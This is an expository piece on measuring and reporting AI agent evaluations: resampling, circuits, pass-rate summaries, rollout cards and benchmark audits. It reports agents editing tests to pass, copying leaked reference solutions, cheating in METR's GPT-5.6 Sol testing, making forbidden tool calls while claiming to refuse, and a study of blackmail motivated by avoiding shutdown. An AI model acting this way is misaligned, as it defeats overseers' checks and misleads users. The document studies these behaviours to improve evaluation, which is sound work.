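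Sampling 100 continuations for every sentence of 20 solutions produces about 288,000 in total. The solutions averaged 4,208 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, the total is roughly 600 million tokens.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a harmful behavior, blackmail. In their scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. A model may repeat a removed idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing.

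Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. These results are good evidence that the stated reason had little effect, though someone reading a single run might easily conclude that self-preservation had caused the blackmail. Macar and colleagues caution that the results don't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the model.

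In another experiment, inserting handwritten sentences that might discourage blackmail had little effect, while inserting sentences that the model itself had produced at that point could sometimes eliminate the behavior. A failed handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter.

To study how a model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less compute. They generated 500 runs for each version of a résumé and sampled only one continuation per sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged their effects. Opposite effects can cancel in this average too, since the same remark might help an applicant in one line of reasoning and hurt in another.

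Resampling an agent is harder than resampling text alone because researchers also have to restore the agent's files and the rest of its environment. Restarting a 50-step run 100 times from each step takes 5,000 continuations. If the chance that the agent rewrites the tests rises only once, researchers can locate the rise by binary search, which takes about six restart points and 600 continuations.

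### A separate average for each mode

Once researchers have labeled the runs, they can calculate a difference in means for each mode. In the cancellation example, they would compare the runs that rewrote the tests with honest runs, then do the same for the runs that hard-coded the answers, which would give +v and −v. If the two differences had been similar, researchers could have safely combined them.

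Getting enough runs is difficult. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from random samples of 5 to 30 examples varied widely. If an agent rewrites the tests in 6% of runs, collecting 200 such runs takes about 3,300 attempts. Restarting from a point where test-rewriting has become likely takes less compute, but continuations of one run share their early steps, so they contain less information than independent runs.

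Researchers can also separate directions without labeling the runs. Hiramatsu and colleagues matched each activation from a set of unsafe responses with the most similar activation from safe responses and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rebuild each difference as a sum of a few recurring directions. Some of the directions in the "unsafe" steering vector were associated with refusing requests. Removing these directions changed the model's behavior in a targeted way, which is better evidence of what they do than their labels alone. But the network could learn only a small number of directions, so it could easily miss one that appeared in very few responses.

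For circuits, Rai and colleagues clustered the examples by their attribution scores and calculated one circuit per cluster. This worked well when the mechanisms clearly differed. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. The clusters' circuits clearly explained different variants in four of these pairs and did so more weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two. Outside these seven pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which someone searching for unknown modes could not do.

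### Different behavior from the same mechanism

An agent can behave in different ways without using different internal mechanisms. For example, one mechanism might compare possible next steps and give "edit the tests" a probability of 6%, and a random draw then determines which step the agent takes. The mechanism that carries out the chosen step could also be the same in every run.

Different circuits for the same task do not necessarily reflect different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for when two different circuits reproduce a model's performance on the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter on a task that requires a model to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different,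 but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They also copied internal activations from runs with common tokens into runs with rare tokens, and found that the activations were interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy a token after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The study can't rule out very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

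Researchers could run a similar experiment on the test-rewriting agent. They would stop honest and test-rewriting runs just before the edit and find several circuits for each mode, using different runs for each circuit. They would test every circuit on new runs of both modes. If both modes share one mechanism, circuits should work about as well on the other mode as on their own. If there are two mechanisms, circuits should work worse on the other mode. Ablating some components should then prevent test-rewriting without affecting honest repairs, and ablating others should do the reverse.

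Even if the experiment found a single mechanism, averaging its activations could still be misleading. The same components might produce +v before the agent makes an honest repair and −v before it rewrites a test. One circuit would then account for both behaviors, but averaging +v and −v would give an activation that matches neither.

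## Choosing and reporting a summary

An update to an agent can look like an improvement under one summary but not under another. Suppose a coding agent attempts the same task 200 times before an update and 200 times after it.

| Runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, pass | 119 | 112 |
| Honest, fail | 51 | 48 |
| Edit the tests, pass | 10 | 30 |
| Give up | 20 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 64.5% | 71.0% |

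The pass rate rises by 6.5 percentage points, although the agent repairs the bug in fewer runs. Passes from test-editing rise by 10 points, while honest passes fall by 3.5. The agent is no better at honest repairs, since the pass rate among its honest runs is 70% both before and after the update.

### What each summary shows

The next table applies the alternatives to these runs. For the trajectory distance, we assume that two runs in the same mode are 0.2 apart on average and two runs in different modes are 0.5 apart. We also assume that the clustering and the labels contain no mistakes.

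| Summary | Before | After | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (pass@1) | 64.5% | 71.0% | None | Test-editing, which counts as success |
| pass^3 | 27% | 36% | Several runs per task | The same |
| pass@3 | 96% | 98% | Several runs per task | The same |
| Outcome consistency | 0.08 | 0.18 | Several runs per task | The same |
| Average trajectory distance | 0.28 | 0.30 | Saved trajectories, 19,900 comparisons per version | Which behavior changed |
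| Clusters from tool names | 180 and 20 runs | 190 and 10 runs | The same, plus reading a few runs per cluster | Test-editing, which merges with honest work |
| Clusters that separate test edits from other edits | 170, 10 and 20 runs | 160, 30 and 10 runs | The same | Whether a cluster is harmful, until someone reads it |
| Label for test-editing | 5% | 15% | A definition, a judge for every run, people to check its flags | Anything nobody defined |

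Every measure based on passes improves. The average distance barely changes, and its value after the update would be the same if the agent had given up 30 times and edited the tests 10 times. Clustering by tool names makes the update look good, because the only change it shows is that the agent gives up less often. Only the more detailed clusters and the label show the increase in test-editing.

The label also needs fewer runs to detect a change. For two versions with n runs each, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates is roughly

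1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The pass rate therefore rises by 6.5 ± 9.1 points and the honest passes fall by 3.5 ± 9.7, so either change could be chance. Test-editing rises by 10 ± 5.8 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

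n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs. That is about 140 runs for the change in test-editing, 810 for the change in the pass rate and 3,100 for the change in honest passes.

### Three ways to score a run that broke the rules

After labeling the runs, evaluators must decide how rule-breaking runs affect the score. METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. The table lists the invented agent's scores next to the three estimates that R&D World reported.

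| Runs that broke the rules | Invented agent | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 64.5% before, 71.0% after | Over 270 hours |
| Left out | 62.6% before, 65.9% after | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as failures | 59.5% before, 56.0% after | 11.3 hours |

Leaving out the test-editing runs still makes the update look like an improvement, because a smaller share of the remaining runs gives up. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding such runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure is best for measuring how often the agent does the work properly, but it can underestimate ability, since an agent that cheated might have succeeded without cheating.

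### Choosing by purpose

The mean is usually enough for ranking systems if evaluators have checked the runs and count violations as failures. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, describes a review of all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard, 208 for each of 14 models. The reviewers set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited a loophole or broken a rule about memory. No model's mean fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and no rank changed. The mean was adequate there because violations were rare, which the reviewers could establish only by checking the runs.

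A deployment decision depends on what each kind of run is worth. Suppose an honest repair is worth 1, a failure or a run that gives up is worth 0, and a run that edits the tests is worth v. The average value of a run is 0.595 + 0.05v before the update and 0.56 + 0.15v after it. The updated agent is better only if

0.10v > 0.035, or v > 0.35

Rewriting a test leaves the bug in place and hides it, so v is probably negative and the company should keep the old version. Even if the fall in honest passes was due to chance and the true honest pass rates are equal, the update would still be worse for any negative v.

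To judge how far it can trust a pass, the company should also check how many passing runs edited the tests. That share rose from 8% (10 of 129) before the update to 21% (30 of 142) after it. If the company needs several repairs in a row to succeed, it can use pass^k and count test-editing as failure. For three runs, this measure falls from 21% to 18% after the update, while the ordinary pass^3 rises.

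For finding unknown behaviors, clustering is more useful, especially when evaluators can compare two groups of runs. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, split trajectories into single actions, have a language model summarize each one, and convert the summaries to embeddings, which they project onto a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map they calculate

difference = density of group g − average density of the other groups

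and people read the actions where the difference is large. On a map that compared the two versions of the coding agent, the region for edits to test files would stand out.

This method exposed a loophole in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a project and asks agents to rewrite it. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of these smaller drops amounts to only about two tasks and could be partly due to chance.

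In three tests, reviewers who followed the map's suggested order reached a confirmed violation after one to four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Each investigation took less than 10 minutes of human reading. An LLM judge was less dependable. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was looking up the correct patch in the version history, the judge called it "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report of the exploit. Their method also misses behaviors that are equally common in every group, because these produce no difference. If both versions of the coding agent edited the tests in 15% of runs, the map would not highlight those edits.

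The best way to track a known violation is to label every run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents could find reference solutions to four benchmarks in leaked version histories or through web searches. The developers of the two language models removed the leaked histories, built a judge to detect these kinds of cheating and ran it on all the evaluation runs in the report. After also reviewing runs by hand, they found no significant reward hacking.

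Labeling every step with a large language model can be too expensive for a company with millions of steps to check. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compares the costs of the alternatives. Searching for text patterns is almost free but finds only behavior with recognizable wording. Embeddings are cheap and cover every step, but they group steps by similarity, not by a definition. A language model can apply a written definition to every step, but it must reread them all whenever the definition changes. Smaller decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability, fall between these in cost, though Dar has not yet tested them across the whole system.

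Dar recommends turning each discovered behavior into a standing check on later runs. For test-editing, this could be a search for changed test files, with a language model reading only the matches. Old clusters are less suitable as standing checks because they can misdescribe an agent whose behavior has changed.

### Rollout cards

Readers can choose among these summaries only if the developer has kept the runs and made them available. Masters and colleagues, who introduced the term "reporting rule", propose publishing a rollout card with each score. It has four parts:

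1. The run record contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's replies, the files produced, the timing, and any failures or cancellations.
2. The view is the part of the record that an analysis reads.
3. The reporting rule turns that view into a score, and the card gives its version and settings.
4. The drops manifest lists what the score leaves out, including the unused fields and the excluded runs.

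For the invented agent, the drops manifest would include the list of changed files, which the score leaves out. A reader could then see that the score could not have detected edits to the tests, and could check the record for them, although the manifest alone would not show that the agent had made any.

Software can generate part of the manifest by logging which fields the scoring program reads. Authors have to declare other losses themselves, such as the score ignoring the order of events. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card doesn't prevent selective reporting.

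Masters and colleagues also audited 50 popular repositories of software for training or evaluating agents. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 11 cases, failures could change the score with no sign of it. In 31, the software dropped or altered failures without a visible count, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. (The total is 51 because one repository has two scoring methods in different categories.) They chose well-known repositories instead of sampling at random, so the counts aren't an estimate for all agent software, but they cover many of the programs behind published scores.

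Such choices can change a score as much as a real improvement does. The SWE-agent scaffold stops runs that exceed a cost limit and leaves some of them out of the file it submits for grading, whereas the coding tool aider counts crashed runs as failures. Before the update, the invented agent gave up in 20 runs. If those runs had been left out of the file, its pass rate would have been 129/180, or 71.7%, instead of 64.5%, which is a bigger gain than the update produced.

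### Scoring the same runs again

Masters and colleagues scored published outputs under different reporting rules. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. The same submissions scored 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. The gap comes from the different standards, not from an error, but a reader who sees only "pass rate" can't tell which standard applies.

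The 16.9-point change on τ-bench is more troubling because both rules were meant to judge whether the agent had served the customer correctly. One rule compared the final database with the correct one, and the other compared the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher depended on the rule. On two benchmarks with short answers or short programs, changing the rule changed scores by only 0.6 and 1.0 points.

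Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, but only 5 involve scoring the same output twice. The other 32 compare separate runs, definitions or settings, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the rule alone.

Researchers can also use saved runs to answer questions that the original score did not cover. The GAP benchmark gives agents harmful requests and records both what they write and which tools they call. Masters and colleagues found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 responses whose text was certified as safe. In nearly all of those 1,002, the agent had told the user that it refused.

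They describe this as a new analysis, but the benchmark's own paper, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), had already made this combination its headline measure. It had also calculated the rate separately for each model and prompt. Among responses with safe text, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that stressed safety to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use. The 20.6% average hides these large differences between agents.

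Three other re-analyses found differences in how agents reached their results that the success rates did not show. In a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used about seven times as many tokens as the median successful one. In 908 attempts to prove mathematical theorems, all 44 one-step attempts succeeded, compared with 74 of the other 864. Neither result shows that extra work causes failure, since agents take longer and fail more often on harder problems. On 20 crossword puzzles, abandoning unpromising branches raised the average reward from 0.32 to 0.44 and reduced the number of different actions from about 49 to 29.

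Saved runs can also expose a faulty score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on 41 airline tasks. The benchmark graded a run only if the conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often stopped in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its runs were graded and the rest counted as failures. When Liu graded the saved runs, without rerunning any agent, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

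In the same audit, 68% of 2,334 airline records listed the grader's actions among the agent's, because the grader had replayed the correct solution to check the result. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the entire correct sequence. Someone clustering these trajectories would find successful behavior that the agent never produced. Liu therefore recommends recording who took each action and publishing the share of runs that received a grade.

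Scoring old runs with new software can introduce errors. On another benchmark, a newer grader failed to recognize the format of four files, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Published scores should therefore include the grader's version.

### A minimum report

A full rollout card is the best option, but even a short report can prevent most of these misunderstandings. It should contain five things:

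1. The number of tasks and the number of runs per task.
2. The distribution of per-task success rates, for example as a histogram.
3. The number of violations of each kind and severity, with a confidence interval.
4. At least one sample trajectory from each behavioral mode that the evaluators found.
5. The number of runs that crashed, received no grade or were left out, with the reasons.

The distribution of per-task success rates matters because few tasks may have a rate near the average. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks every time, 28 tasks never, and the other 45 only some of the time.

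Violation counts need an interval even when the count is zero. Sample trajectories let readers check the evaluators' labels for themselves. The samples should include typical runs, since showing only the strangest ones would make the agent look worse than it is.

A paper can report its exclusions briefly, as Cartagena and Teixeira do. They planned 17,496 runs and collected 18,144 records, removed 648 duplicates and 76 records with errors, and analyzed the remaining 17,420.

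Two other papers propose similar lists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separating what an agent attempted, what it completed, what it did within policy, and what an outside check confirmed it achieved. It also recommends running repeated trials and reporting how severe the failures were. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls for exact software versions, full logs, a classification of failures, and performance profiles instead of single estimates. Both lists add useful items, but neither mentions excluded runs, which the audit of repositories suggests are the most neglected item.

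Most of the report on the updated coding agent fits in a few sentences: "We ran the agent 200 times on one task and excluded no runs. It passed in 142 runs, 112 of them honestly. It edited the tests in 30 runs (15%, 95% interval 10% to 21%) and gave up in 10." The evaluators would add links to a few trajectories of each kind.

### Objections to fuller reports

Cost is a serious objection to repeated runs. *FlyAOC* (2026) observes that several influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and OSWorld, published scores without confidence intervals because agent runs are expensive. Cartagena and Teixeira paid only about $120 for their whole experiment, but each of their runs needed only one to three model calls, while a long coding task can need hundreds.

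The other items require far fewer resources once the runs exist. *FlyAOC* calculates its intervals by resampling saved results, which requires no new runs. Storage is rarely a problem. In Masters and colleagues' published collection, the τ-bench runs take up about 91 kilobytes each, and even the detailed records of agent teams take up only about 4 megabytes per run. A laboratory that can run each task only once can still publish its exclusions, violations and sample trajectories, and state that it has not measured variation between runs.

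Privacy can rule out publishing complete trajectories, which may contain customers' messages, passwords or a company's code. A rollout card lets the publisher remove sensitive fields or restrict access, and record what is missing and why. But removing the content of edits also removes the evidence of test-editing, so readers have to trust the developer's labels. Letting an outside evaluator see the full record partly solves this problem. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but required that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve METR's published account, which makes the check less independent.

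Published trajectories can also leak test answers to later agents, which can raise their scores substantially. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that the score on a set of science problems based on published papers fell by 0.447, on a scale from 0 to 1, when agents couldn't reach the source of the answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reduces the risk of leaks by encrypting its trajectories and publishing a script that decrypts them. This keeps the answers out of ordinary web searches and still allowed Liu to audit the leaderboard, but it wouldn't stop an agent that ran the script. Developers who consider this too risky can still publish the counts and intervals, which contain no answers.

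Many readers need a single number, and a leaderboard needs one to sort its entries. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing a corrected score next to the raw pass rate. Its correction removes faulty tasks, which raised the average score on all five benchmarks compared, by as much as 13 percentage points on one. Violations can be reported in the same format. The updated coding agent's entry could give 56% as its corrected score, next to its raw pass rate of 71% and its 15% rate of test-editing. Readers could then rank agents by corrected score, as long as the leaderboard counted violations as failures for every agent.
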